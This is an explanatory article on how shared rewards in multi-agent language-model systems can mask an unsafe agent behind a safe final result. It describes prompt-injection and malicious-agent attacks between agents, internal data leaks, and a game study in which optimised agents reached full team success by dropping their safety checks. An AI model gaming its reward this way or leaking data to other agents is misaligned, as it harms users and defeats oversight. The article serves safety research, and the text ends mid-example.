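# Local and global reward in multi-agent AI systems: how a safe group result can hide an unsafe agent

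## Agents that share a task and a score

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI models, now mostly large language models, that work on one task and deliver one result. Developers often train these groups by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces an output, receives a numerical score, and then changes so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers often score only the group's final result. A group can therefore receive the highest score for a safe result even if one member did something unsafe while working on it, and that member is then trained on the same score as the others.

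The smallest case has two models, a drafter and a reviewer. The drafter answers a user's question but includes an unsafe passage, such as instructions for making a toxic gas. The reviewer deletes the passage and sends the rest to the user. A grader who sees only this safe answer gives it a 1, where a harmful answer would have got a 0. The training program gives the 1 to both models, although only the reviewer earned it, so the drafter gets the top score for a dangerous draft.

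The drafter and the reviewer are both *agents*. An agent is one model, or one role that a model plays, that produces its own output inside a larger system. A single model can be both drafter and reviewer if the developer gives it two sets of instructions. The *system output* is the answer that reaches the user, and the *aggregation rule* is the procedure that turns the agents' individual outputs into that answer. The rule here is review with deletion, while other systems use a vote or a program that picks the best of several candidates. A *global reward* is a score for the system output. It is called a *shared reward* when every agent receives it unchanged, as here. A *local reward* is a score for one agent's own response. If the grader had scored the draft before the reviewer edited it, the drafter's local reward would have been 0.

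*Credit assignment* means working out how much each agent's behaviour contributed to a shared result. For teams of language models, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, define a message's credit as how much it raised or lowered the final score, on average, compared with other messages the agent could have written at the same point. A shared reward doesn't separate these contributions, because every message in a run gets the same number.

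Real systems come close to the example. In *The Alignment Waltz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Meta and Johns Hopkins University trained one model to answer users and another to comment on the answers. If the commenting model judges that a draft is unsafe or refuses a harmless request, the first model gets the comments and writes a new version. On WildJailbreak, a collection of prompts designed to trick models into harmful answers, the original model gave unsafe responses 39.0% of the time, compared with 4.6% for the trained pair. Their training differs from the example in an important way, because a judge model labels every version of the answer, including the first draft. An unsafe draft therefore gets its own bad score even if the revision is fine.

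Let *q* be the probability that the reviewer catches an unsafe passage, and assume for simplicity that the reviewer leaves safe drafts alone. An unsafe draft may also be better at the task itself, because a drafter that ignores safety limits may write a fuller explanation, and much of that improvement can survive after the reviewer cuts the dangerous lines. So let an unsafe draft raise the task score by *g*, whether or not the reviewer removes the passage, where *g* may be zero. Both agents then score 1 for a safe draft. For an unsafe draft, they score 1 + *g* if the reviewer catches the passage and *g* if the reviewer misses it, for an average of *q*(1 + *g*) + (1 − *q*)*g* = *q* + *g*. With *q* = 0.9 and *g* = 0.05, for instance, unsafe drafts score 0.95 on average, compared with 1 for safe drafts.

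### What a training step does with the score

A language model has no fixed answer to a prompt. It gives each possible answer a probability and draws one, and reinforcement learning shifts the probabilities. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this kind of training, describes the cycle: the model generates answers to a set of prompts, a second model scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the first model's weights in light of the scores. In the simplest methods the adjustment for one answer has the form

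change in weights ∝ (*R* − *b*) × ∇ log π(answer | prompt)

where π is the probability that the model gives to the answer, the gradient ∇ log π is the direction in which the weights must move to make that answer more likely, *R* is the score and *b* is the *baseline*. The baseline is a reference score for comparison. An answer that beats it becomes more likely, an answer that falls short of it becomes less likely, and an answer that exactly matches it changes nothing. In the plainest version, for which Lambert gives code in a course on the subject, the baseline is the average score of the batch.

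Suppose the drafter writes ten drafts for one prompt, three of them unsafe, and *g* is zero. If the reviewer catches all three unsafe passages, all ten results score 1, so every difference from the average is zero and the drafter learns nothing from the batch about safe and unsafe writing. If the reviewer misses one, nine results score 1 and one scores 0, so the average is 0.9. The missed draft gets −0.9 and becomes less likely. The other nine get +0.1 each and become more likely, including the two unsafe drafts that the reviewer cleaned up. The three unsafe drafts still get a negative total (−0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 = −0.7), so the batch trains the drafter towards safety, but only because the reviewer missed one of them.

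Without a baseline, every draft with a score of 1 would become more likely, dull or good, and the model would sort them out only slowly and with a lot of random drift. Subtracting a baseline makes the updates steadier without changing their average direction, as long as the baseline does not depend on what the agent itself wrote. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) prove this in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* for systems in which several agents act and only one output earns a reward. It holds because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so an equal push on every answer cancels out on average. A batch average breaks the condition slightly because it includes each answer's own score. Chen and colleagues avoid this by comparing each message with the average of its alternatives, which stops a message "from raising the bar it is judged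 against".

A shared reward adds a lot of noise, which a baseline can reduce. The drafter's score varies with the reviewer's lapses, which the drafter does not control. In a larger group, as Ben-Gal and Tong point out, each agent's update is affected by the luck of every other agent. But no baseline of this kind can change what the score measures. If a caught unsafe draft and a safe draft both score 1, subtracting the same amount from both leaves them equal.

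### How the agents are connected

The drafter and the reviewer form a short chain. *AdvEvo-MARL*, a method for training groups of agents to resist attacks, uses systems of three agents in three layouts, which cover most of those in the literature on this problem. In a chain, the agents work one after another, and each sees only the previous agent's message. In a tree, two lower agents exchange messages, and an agent above them summarizes the exchange and writes the final output. In a fully connected system, every agent can exchange messages with every other agent.

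The layout determines which agents can catch an unsafe passage and which agents read it before it is caught. In a chain, a passage that the second agent deletes does not reach the third. In a fully connected system, all the other agents may read the passage, and perhaps build on it, before any of them objects. Ben-Gal and Tong add a layout in which several agents answer the same prompt without seeing each other's work, and a program called a router picks one answer to deploy. The rejected answers never reach the user, and the global reward does not cover them.

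Deployed systems can be much larger than any of these. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field up to May 2026, cites a figure from the Chinese company Moonshot of up to 300 sub-agents working under one coordinating model in its Kimi K2.6. No outside group has reproduced that number. But systems are clearly getting larger, which makes credit assignment harder. Zhang argues that when a long run with many participants gets only one final score, the effect of any single decision becomes difficult to tell from noise. The survey collects 84 works and labels the kind of reward in 51 of them. Ten of those use a shared reward and 15 use a hybrid of several kinds. Because the works were hand-picked, these counts are weak evidence of how common each practice is, but they do show that shared reward is in current use.

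### Where the problem comes from

Economists had already described this difficulty in human teams. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz, in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), considered two men who lift heavy cargo into a truck together. The total weight loaded doesn't show how much each man contributed. Alchian and Demsetz concluded that somebody has to watch the men work, and argued that firms exist partly because of this need. Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) formalized the problem. Effort is a burden on the worker, the employer cannot see it, and the worker gets only a share of what the team produces. The worker may then hold back effort even when its benefit to the team would outweigh the burden.

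Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applies Holmström's model to language agents in a text game. Each agent must choose among options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only a partner can find out which one, by making a query that the game penalises, and then post a warning. Malenfant used an automatic method to rewrite the agents' instructions to raise the game's score. With Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the agents' use of queries fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In the training episodes the unsafe option was always the one that looked most attractive, and the new instructions exploited this pattern. When Malenfant changed the pattern and kept the instructions, success dropped to 12.5% in one variant and to zero in another. The setting is artificial, and because the game penalises queries, the score itself favoured dropping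 them. Still, the team reached perfect success while its agents almost entirely stopped checking for each other, which was the behaviour the game was built to study, and only a record of what each agent did made this visible.

The comparison with workers holds only in part. An employer has to divide the pay, and Holmström's problem arises because each worker gets only a small share. A training program can give every agent the whole score. That removes the conflict over shares but leaves the older problem from Alchian and Demsetz, that nobody can tell from the total who did what. Bad work by the drafter can also be harder to detect than slacking by one of the two men loading the truck. Slacking makes the day's load smaller, so a patient observer could eventually learn something from the changes, but if a perfect reviewer fixes the drafter's mistakes, the result does not get worse at all.

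In computer science, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) stated the question in general form in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*. They studied large collections of agents that each learn by reinforcement with little central control, as in the routing of data through a network. The designer has a "world utility", which measures how well the whole system does, and must give each agent a private utility to learn from. Wolpert and Tumer wanted private utilities with two properties: each agent has a realistic chance of doing well on its own utility, and the world utility is high when the agents do well on theirs. They worried that agents would work at cross-purposes, as when herders each add one more animal to a common pasture and ruin it. A shared reward removes this conflict because all agents are rewarded for the same result. It does less well on the first property, since an agent among hundreds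 can barely detect its own effect on the total. Wolpert and Tumer's later work on difference rewards addresses this problem.

That early work does not address unsafe behaviour. Its aim is to improve the performance of the whole system, so an agent's mistakes matter only if they affect that performance. Much of the recent research on language models has the same aim. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), for example, objects to a shared final reward because two cooperating models get the same signal even when one of them contributes little or damages the result. Unlike some unsafe behaviour, damage to the result can show up in the score.

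*AdvEvo-MARL* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, October 2025) makes the safety version of this argument. Pan and colleagues train two groups of agents against each other. Attackers write prompts meant to draw harmful output from the system, and defenders try to do their ordinary tasks without giving in. Every agent's reward includes a term for correct formatting. Otherwise, the attackers' reward depends only on whether the final output achieves their harmful goal. Pan and colleagues thought a reward based only on the final output was inadequate for the defenders, because "an individual agent may receive misleading feedback due to the behavior of others". As in the drafter's case, some agents may respond unsafely while the combined output is harmless. They therefore score each defender's own response as well as the system output. The argument takes up only a few sentences of the paper, and none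 of the experiments compares defenders trained with and without the local score.

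## When the combined output hides an unsafe part

*Masking* is the mismatch that worried Pan and colleagues, in which a harmless result contains an unsafe response. An episode is one run of the system on one task. Each agent's output gets a label of 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, and the system output is labeled the same way. Masking occurs in an episode when at least one agent's output is labeled 1 and the system output is labeled 0.

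The definition assumes the labels are correct. If a dangerous passage reaches the user and the grader misses it, a better grader would solve the problem. Masking can occur even with a perfect grader, because the dangerous passage is no longer in the text being graded.

Researchers can report masking as a share of all episodes or only of those in which some agent was unsafe, and the two figures can differ widely. Suppose the drafter writes an unsafe draft 30% of the time and the reviewer catches 90% of those. Masking then occurs in 27% of all episodes, but in 90% of the episodes with an unsafe draft. The 90% is the reviewer's catch rate, while the 27% also depends on how often the drafter writes an unsafe draft.

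### The aggregation rule decides what stays hidden

Suppose three agents answer the same question and one answer contains instructions for making a toxic gas. If the system takes a majority vote, the two safe answers win and mask the unsafe one. If a router picks one answer, it may pick the dangerous one. If the system sends all three answers to the user, the user receives the instructions. The agents' answers are the same in each case, so masking depends on both the outputs and the aggregation rule.

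| Aggregation rule | The result is harmful when | What follows from a safe result |
|---|---|---|
| Review with deletion | the draft is unsafe and the reviewer misses it | nothing about the draft |
| Majority vote of *n* agents | more than half of the votes are unsafe | at most (*n* − 1)/2 votes were unsafe |
| Selection by a router | the chosen candidate is unsafe | the chosen candidate was safe |
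| Final editor | the edited text is unsafe | nothing about the texts the editor received |
| Harmful if any part is harmful | at least one part is unsafe | every part was safe |

When a reviewer checks the work, an unsafe draft stays hidden with probability *q*, the reviewer's catch rate. A vote gives slightly more information. If nine agents vote and the result is safe, at most four of them voted unsafely. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) also describes a weighted vote, in which each agent's vote is weighted by its reliability and the answer with the highest total weight wins. Weighting can hide more than a plain vote, because an agent with a small weight may vote unsafely for a long time without changing any result.

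Ben-Gal and Tong study a router that scores every candidate answer and then draws one at random, with better odds for higher scores. Candidate *j* is chosen with probability

*p*ⱼ = (1 − ε) × exp(*s*ⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ₖ/τ) + ε/*K*

where *s*ⱼ is its score, τ sets how strongly the router favours high scores, *K* is the number of candidates, and ε is the share of draws in which the router ignores the scores. If only candidate *j* is unsafe, masking occurs with probability 1 − *p*ⱼ. A router that has learned to distrust this agent drives the first term towards zero and leaves ε/*K*. With nine candidates and ε = 0.1, that is about 0.011, so the unsafe answer reaches the user roughly once in 90 episodes. Those rare failures are all that the global reward can reveal about the agent's safety.

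A final editor reads the other agents' work and writes the answer. *Credibility Scoring* says this kind of coordinator smooths out inconsistencies and guards against local errors. This helps the user, but it also removes evidence of the errors from the text that earns the reward. An editor can also combine harmless pieces into something harmful. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) argues more generally that individually well-aligned models can produce collective outcomes that none of them was trained to produce.

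A safe result proves that every part was safe only under the last rule in the table. Under that rule, the system's label is the maximum of the agents' labels, so a system label of zero means that every agent's label is zero. Some systems already work this way, for instance when each agent sends its own emails or runs its own commands and no later step can undo the harm. In other systems, a developer can apply the rule when grading, by inspecting every agent's output and failing the episode if any of them is unsafe. This requires judging each part, which scoring only the final answer was meant to avoid. The developer also has to keep the separate judgements to tell which agent was at fault in a failed episode.

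Systems often apply several rules in a row. Ben-Gal and Tong describe these as layers; parallel solvers followed by an editor, for example, form two layers. Masking accumulates across layers. If a router picks the one unsafe candidate 20% of the time and a reviewer then catches 90% of unsafe passages, harm reaches the user in 2% of episodes and masking occurs in the other 98%.

### How often one unsafe vote changes a majority

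Voting allows an exact calculation. Let *n* agents, with *n* odd, vote on whether to carry out a dangerous request, and call a vote to go ahead unsafe. Take one agent that has voted unsafely, and suppose that each of the others does so independently with probability *p*. The agent's vote changes the result only if the other *n* − 1 votes split evenly, with (*n* − 1)/2 on each side. Any particular even split has probability *p*^((*n*−1)/2) × (1 − *p*)^((*n*−1)/2), and there are C(*n* − 1, (*n* − 1)/2) ways to choose which of the other agents are on the unsafe side. The chance that the one vote matters is therefore

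C(*n* − 1, (*n* − 1)/2) × [*p*(1 − *p*)]^((*n*−1)/2)

For *p* = 0.1 it is 0.18 with three agents, 0.049 with five and 0.0046 with nine. The table lists these figures with two others that follow from the same assumptions when each of the *n* agents votes unsafely 10% of the time.

| Agents | Chance that one unsafe vote changes the result | Episodes with a harmful result | Episodes with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
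| 3 | 18% | 2.8% | 24.3% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.86% | 40.1% |
| 9 | 0.46% | 0.09% | 61.2% |

Going from three voters to nine makes harmful results about thirty times rarer. But each agent is no safer than before, and with more agents, at least one is more likely to misbehave, so masking rises from about a quarter of episodes to well over half.

The same arithmetic shows that redundancy weakens the safety signal in a shared reward. If a safe result scores 1 and a harmful one scores 0, an agent's average reward is lower for unsafe votes than for safe ones by exactly the chance that its vote decides the result. With nine agents the gap is 0.0046, so only about one unsafe vote in 218 lowers the reward. In the other cases, the other eight votes settle the result. The chance that all 100 episodes in a batch end safely, leaving the agents with no information about safety from the reward, is about 91%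 with nine agents and about 6% with three. Under this rule, the reward responds strongly to unsafe votes only after they have become common. At *p* = 0.3, a single unsafe vote decides a nine-agent result about 14% of the time.

The way votes are combined also affects how often the result is harmful. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) compares a flat vote of nine workers with a hierarchy, in which three leads each collect three votes and pass on only the majority. If four workers vote unsafely, two under one lead and two under another, the flat vote is still safe by five to four, but in the hierarchy two of the three leads report an unsafe majority and the result is harmful. When each worker votes unsafely with probability *p* = 0.1, the hierarchy produces harmful results about 0.23% of the time, compared with 0.09% for the flat vote, and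 a single unsafe vote decides the result about twice as often. If the leads pass on the number of unsafe votes instead of only the majority, the hierarchy gives the same results as the flat vote.

All of this assumes that the agents err independently, which is doubtful for language models. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) points out that agents with shared pretraining often make the same mistake for the same reasons, and a majority vote then selects the mistake. Agents can also come to share errors by reading each other's work. In *POIROT* (2026), agents voted on which component had caused a failure. When they voted without seeing one another's assessments, they usually named the faulty component. When they read the assessments first, nearly all of them also named an additional component, which then received at least as many votes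 as the faulty one.

*Selective Verification* represents this dependence with a hidden shared failure that raises every worker's error rate. Suppose that something in the wording of 10% of requests tricks the models, and each then votes unsafely with probability 0.55. On the other 90%, the probability is 0.05. Each agent is still unsafe 10% of the time overall. But a nine-agent vote now gives a harmful result in 6.2% of episodes, compared with 0.09% if errors were independent. An agent's unsafe vote decides the result 14% of the time instead of 0.46%, and masking falls from 61% of episodes to 37%. Correlated errors therefore weaken the protection but strengthen the training signal, because the other agents make up for an unsafe vote less often.

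### What the rewards alone can reveal

Someone who knows the aggregation rule and the error rates can do calculations like these, but a record of rewards alone provides much less information. Ben-Gal and Tong prove in their Proposition 1 that the distribution of rewards cannot show which agent mattered. Their proof uses only two coin flips.

Two agents each flip a fair coin and output 0 or 1. In one system, the mechanism always deploys agent 1's output. In another system with identical agents, it always deploys agent 2's. The reward is simply the deployed number. Both systems therefore earn 1 half of the time and 0 the other half. Ben-Gal and Tong measure how much agent 1's action moves the expected reward with

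E[*G* | *H*, *A*₁] − E[*G* | *H*]

where *G* is the reward, *H* is the prompt and *A*₁ is what agent 1 did. When agent 1's output is deployed, this quantity is +½ or −½, depending on its coin. When agent 2's is deployed, it is always zero. Any method that looks only at the distribution of rewards gets the same input from both systems and must give the same answer, so it is wrong about at least one of them. The construction fits inside any system with two or more agents, whether they work side by side or in sequence.

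Let 1 stand for a safe answer and 0 for a harmful one. Retraining agent 1 would fix the system that deploys its output but not the other one, and a developer could not tell from the scores alone which system they had, no matter how many scores they recorded. Ben-Gal and Tong note, however, that data pairing each reward with the agents' actions do identify the quantity. In the first system, a developer with logs would notice within a few episodes that the reward always equals agent 1's output.

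Logs of this kind solve the problem of the two coins but don't remove masking. If a perfect reviewer edits every draft, safe and unsafe drafts both lead to a score of 1 in the log. We can correctly infer from this that the drafts made no difference to the score, but somebody has to judge the drafts themselves to learn that some were dangerous.

Safety testers face a similar limit. *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety* (2026) studies systems in which a planner model receives a request and delegates the work to an executor model. A tester might find that such a pair complies with harmful requests more often than a single model does. The higher rate could come from the planner's rewording of the request, its choice to refuse or pass the work on, the suggestion that somebody has already approved the task, or the particular pairing of models. To measure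 each effect separately, the paper tests each harmful scenario directly, with a planner, and with approval wording. It also finds that a model's safety under direct questioning can be a poor guide to its safety inside the pipeline.

### Attack success and contagion in AdvEvo-MARL

Pan and colleagues measured harm at both the group and agent levels. Their *attack success rate* is the share of test episodes in which the system's final response is harmful. Their *contagion rate* is the share of agents that behave unsafely at any point in an episode. They tested groups of three agents, mostly built on Qwen2.5 models with 3 or 7 billion parameters, in chain, tree and fully connected layouts. The comparison included undefended groups, groups in which every agent checks its own input, groups with one external inspector that reads and corrects all messages, and groups trained with AdvEvo-MARL.

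One of the attacks, AutoInject, inserts adversarial prompts into the messages between agents. In the fully connected layout, on problems from the AIME mathematics competition, the 7-billion-parameter systems gave these results:

| System | Attack success | Contagion |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 33.33% | 67.78% |
| Self-checking agents | 15% | 58.89% |
| External inspector | 5% | 47.78% |
| Trained with AdvEvo-MARL | 3.33% | 45.22% |

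The inspector removed 85% of the harmful results but only about 30% of the contagion. Training reduced them by 90% and 33%, respectively. A developer who saw only the attack success column would conclude that either defence had nearly solved the problem, although almost half of the agents still behaved unsafely at some point.

Attack success counts episodes and contagion counts agents, so the difference between the two columns is not the masking rate. With an inspector, a contagion rate of 47.78% might mean that all three agents misbehaved in nearly half of the episodes, or that one or two misbehaved in every episode. Either way, at least 47.78% of the episodes contained an unsafe agent. Only 5% of episodes ended in harm, so masking occurred in at least 42.78% of episodes and perhaps as many as 95%. The definition includes the word "any", so an agent that misbehaves once and then corrects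 itself still adds to the contagion rate.

The difference between inspection and training is too small to mean much. The AIME set has 60 problems, so if each system attempted each problem once, 5% and 3.33% correspond to three harmful episodes and two.

In other layouts, the gap between contagion and attack success can nearly vanish or reverse. Under the same attack, the undefended 7B chain had an attack success rate of 13.33% and a contagion rate of 15%. In the tree, attack success was 31.67%, higher than contagion at 22.5%. This can happen because a single compromised agent can spoil the result if it writes the final output. The fully connected layout shows the widest gaps, which is consistent with every agent there being able to read an injected message.

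A different attack, NetSafe, gives one randomly chosen agent malicious traits. Under this attack, training the 3B chain reduced attack success from 11.88% to 6.93%, but contagion barely changed, from 36.14% to 35.64%. In the fully connected 3B system, attack success fell from 42.57% to 0.27% and contagion from 54.7% to 3.65%. Training therefore made the agents themselves much safer in the fully connected system but not in the chain, and attack success alone would not have shown this difference.

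Pan and colleagues do not say whether the planted attacker in NetSafe counts as an unsafe agent. If it counted automatically, contagion could never fall below one third in a group of three, yet several entries are near zero, including 0% for GPT-4o-mini in the chain and the tree. The attacker may still count when it misbehaves. That could explain why contagion stayed just above one third in the trained 3B chain (35.64%) and tree (34.98%), because one planted agent misbehaving in nearly every episode would produce about that figure. AutoInject alters messages rather than agents, so the AIME comparison does not have this problem.

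*INFA-Guard* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a defence against the spread of malicious messages, explicitly separates planted attackers from *infected* agents. An agent is infected in a given round if it is not an attacker, gave a safe response at the start, and gives an unsafe one in that round. This definition keeps attackers out of the count and would make contagion figures easier to interpret, but it is too narrow as a general measure of masking. The drafter in the running example was unsafe from its first draft without being attacked, so it would never count as infected.

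The text of the AdvEvo-MARL paper does not always match its table. The text says the trained models keep contagion below 35% in all settings, but the table lists 45.22% for the 7B system in the comparison above and 50.42% for the 3B system. The text also gives 65.53% as the highest attack success rate of a competing system in the fully connected layout, but in the table that number is a contagion rate, and the attack success rate beside it is 34.85%. The abstract, including the version listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, reports attack success and task accuracy and does not mention contagion.

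### Other measurements at both levels

*Evo-MARL* (2025), an earlier method from the same group, includes a test similar to the drafter and reviewer example. An agent that is easy to trick responds to a harmful request, and three benign agents then decide in turn whether to agree with the response. The test counts only prompts that have already tricked the first agent, so every counted episode begins with an unsafe response. The share of episodes that don't end in a harmful result therefore directly measures masking. An attack success rate of 20% would mean that masking occurred in the other 80%.

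The largest measurement concerns privacy. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that sent a patient's complete medical record to another agent, then returned an appointment confirmation with no leaked data. To find out how common this is, the researchers ran 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work on five models, which gave 4,979 usable records. Each system had a coordinator and a worker, and the researchers checked the final answer, the messages between the two agents, and their shared memory.

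Sensitive data appeared in the final answer in 27.2% of the records, and in at least one of the three places in 68.9%. These figures come from applying two of the rules in the table of aggregation rules to the same records. In 2,076 records, or 41.7%, the final answer was clean but sensitive data had leaked inside the system. The abstract describes this as 41.7% of violations, but it is 41.7% of all records and about 60% of those with a leak. A check of final answers alone would therefore have missed most of the records with a leak.

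El Yagoubi and colleagues also ran every scenario with a single agent, which leaked data in its answer 43.2% of the time. Switching to two agents lowered that rate to 27.2%, which looks like a clear improvement in privacy, but it made leaks more common across everything the agents wrote. Even in the roughly half of the records that involved no attack, the answer leaked data in 26.6% and the messages in 69.3%.

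Their test of defences shows the same pattern as the inspector result. In a set of scenarios without attacks, a filter on the final output reduced leaks in the answer from 48% to 1%, but leaks inside the system stayed at 31%. This is expected because the filter doesn't touch the internal messages. A reward based on the filtered answers would be nearly perfect, so it would give the agents almost no reason to send less data to each other.

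How bad the internal leaks are depends on the definition. El Yagoubi and colleagues count a leak whenever an agent passes on data that the task doesn't require, even to another agent in the same system. Many companies would tolerate some of these leaks. Part of the paper treats all the protected data as off limits for internal messages, which would raise the numbers further. The detection seems sound, since a human expert agreed with 94 of 100 sampled leaks. The rates vary widely between models. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 28.1% of the records had a leak in the messages and 3.3% in the answer, compared with 96.2% and 47.5% for Mistral Large. These are older models, and although all five leaked more often in the messages than in the answer, the size of the gap varied.

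The combined output can also expose a fault that looks fairly minor in the faulty agent's own response. *HARP* (2026) reports separate harm scores for the agent at fault (local harm) and for the whole system (global harm). When an attacker compromised a single specialist in an undefended workflow, the average local harm was 0.22 and the average global harm was 0.87, because later agents reused the specialist's output and based decisions on it.

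## Three ways feedback can mislead an individual agent

Pan and colleagues called an agent's feedback misleading when it depends on the behaviour of other agents. That description covers three separate faults. *Noise* means the score varies for reasons unrelated to the agent's own output, so a single update may move the agent in the wrong direction even though the updates are right on average. *Bias* means the updates are wrong even on average, because they move the agent towards something other than the best result for the system. *Blindness* means the score leaves out something that matters, so an agent can maximise it and still keep a dangerous habit.

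A developer can reduce noise with more data and remove bias by changing who receives the score. Neither step helps with blindness, which includes masking.

### Noise from the other agents

Ben-Gal and Tong call a training signal *gradient-correct* if it moves each agent, on average, in the direction in which the system's expected reward rises fastest. If *X* is the signal that an agent receives and *J* is the system's expected reward, the condition is

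E[*X* × ∇ log π(answer | prompt)] = ∇*J*

where both gradients refer to that agent's own weights. A shared reward satisfies this condition. To see why, write *J* as a sum over the answers the agent might give, multiplying the probability of each answer by the average reward *G* that follows it. A change in the agent's weights changes only the probabilities, and the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Therefore

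∇*J* = Σₐ ∇π(*a*) × E[*G* | *a*] = Σₐ π(*a*) ∇ log π(*a*) × E[*G* | *a*] = E[*G* × ∇ log π(*a*)]

This is the *score-function identity*. It holds for any number of agents and any aggregation rule, because the other agents' behaviour enters only through E[*G* | *a*], the average reward after answer *a*.

The identity only concerns averages, so in a single episode a safe agent may be penalized for another agent's failure. Suppose three agents vote, each unsafe 10% of the time, and a harmful result needs at least two unsafe votes. In 27 out of 28 harmful results, the third vote was safe, but that voter gets a 0 like the others. Over many episodes, unsafe votes still score 0.18 lower on average, because a single vote decides the result 18% of the time. The error is noise that averages out with enough data. Within one long run, correct actions can likewise be penalized for an earlier mistake.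 *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, gives the example of a wrong tool call at the third turn, which gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

The noise grows with the size of the team. Suppose *n* agents each choose at random between an action that adds a point to the team's total and one that adds nothing. The agents see only the total. An agent's own choice changes the total by one point, while the other agents' choices make it vary with a standard deviation of √(*n* − 1)/2, which is 5 points for a team of 101. To estimate the effect of its own choice with a standard error of half a point, an agent needs about 4(*n* − 1) trials, or 400 for this team.

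A cleverer learning method can't avoid this in the worst case, as Bagnell and Ng proved in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2005). Their hardest case is almost the same game. Each of *n* agents has one right action, and the global reward is the share of agents that chose correctly. Any method that sees only this reward needs at least

(0.32*n* + ln ¼) / ln(*n* + 1)

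trials before it can come within 0.05 of the best possible reward in every such game. The proof counts possible records. One trial returns one of *n* + 1 values, so *m* trials can produce at most (*n* + 1)^*m* different records, and a deterministic method can end up with at most that many different policies. But there are 2^*n* ways to assign the right actions, and any one policy does well on only a tiny fraction of them. With 100,000 traffic lights and one trial a day, the formula gives about 2,800 days. (Bagnell and Ng speak of the order of 100,000 days, which leaves out the logarithm.)

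If each agent could see its own reward, one trial would be enough in this game, since an agent that got nothing would know to switch. More generally, Bagnell and Ng prove that when each agent directly influences only a limited number of neighbours, the number of trials needed with local rewards and enough exploration grows only logarithmically with *n*.

The global reward in their proof is the average of the local rewards, so every agent's mistake lowers it a little, though it takes many trials to detect the effect. Wolpert and Tumer saw the same pattern in a game in which each agent picks a night and crowding lowers the score. Agents trained on the global reward eventually found the best arrangement, but had more difficulty as the group grew. A masked draft doesn't lower the global reward at all, so more trials don't help to detect it.

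### How much noise costs in practice

Ben-Gal and Tong measured this noise in language models. Their agents were copies of Llama-3.2-3B, each with its own small set of trainable weights, and they worked on school-level word problems from GSM8K. Every agent wrote an answer, a router picked one, and only that answer earned a reward. They compared shared reward with a *contribution signal*, which is the shared reward minus an estimate of what the router would have earned without the agent. The estimate must not use the agent's own output, so that the gradient stays correct. They measured noise as the average squared size of an agent's update. Before any training, the contribution signal for one of the three roles had 0.41 times the noise of shared reward with three agents, 0.15 times with six, and 0.09 times with nine.

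Ben-Gal and Tong then tested whether less noise leads to better training. Each team had nine agents, six of which learned. These six were three identical copies in each of two roles. The copies in a role received the same prompts, the same selected answers and the same rewards, but each learned from a different signal, so the team's luck could not explain differences between them. They fixed their predictions before running any team, and trained 21 teams at five learning rates. A copy "collapsed" if its accuracy ended more than 5 percentage points below that of the untrained agent.

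| Learning rate | Shared reward: change in accuracy (points) | Shared reward: copies collapsed | Contribution signal: change in accuracy (points) | Contribution signal: copies collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | +0.3 | 0 of 10 | +4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.00001 | +2.8 | 0 of 10 | +4.9 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.00002 | −11.7 | 4 of 10 | +8.3 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.00004 | −45.2 | 6 of 6 | −7.5 | 3 of 6 |
| 0.00008 | −58.4 | 6 of 6 | −49.7 | 5 of 6 |

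The main test covers the three lower rates. There the copy with the contribution signal beat the copy with the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons, a result that chance alone would produce less than once in 10,000 attempts. It also tolerated twice the learning rate. This fits a standard bound: a step of size η along a gradient-correct update raises the expected reward on average if

η < 2‖∇*J*‖² / (*L* × E‖update‖²)

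where *L* limits how quickly the slope of *J* can change. Halving the average squared size of the update therefore doubles the largest step that the bound allows. With each signal at its own best rate, the contribution signal's advantage was 5.5 points, but the 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 20.

The advantage disappeared with three agents. Over seven runs for each signal, average accuracy rose by 4.6 points with shared reward, 3.4 with the contribution signal, and 3.3 with a hybrid version designed to be less noisy. These differences are too small to show that any signal was better than the others, and all four predictions about training failed. In one of the hybrid runs, an agent's accuracy fell from 54% to 22% in the second half of training, so lower average noise did not guarantee that an agent would avoid collapse.

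Estimating a contribution can also add more noise than it removes. The estimate divides by the probability that the router picks a given agent, and once a trained router picks one agent most of the time, that probability becomes very small for the other agents. In three-agent teams with such a router, the estimated contribution was 15.4 times as noisy as shared reward late in training, while the exact contribution would have been about half as noisy as shared reward. The nine-agent test avoided this problem because its router picked uniformly at random.

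A poorly chosen baseline is another source of noise. Zhang describes what happens when the training program compares every agent's scores with one average for the whole team. An agent that usually scores 0.9 in a team that averages 0.5 is pushed towards almost everything it writes. These pushes cancel out in the long run but make the individual updates large and erratic. *Dr. MAS* (2026), a method built to solve this problem, compares each agent's scores with that agent's own average.

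### Bias from paying only the selected agent

A developer could try to stop other agents' luck from affecting an agent's score by rewarding only the agent whose answer the router deployed. Ben-Gal and Tong call this rule *winner-take-all* and show its flaw in a system of two agents. For a given prompt, the router deploys agent 1's answer with probability 0.8 and agent 2's with probability 0.2. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0.

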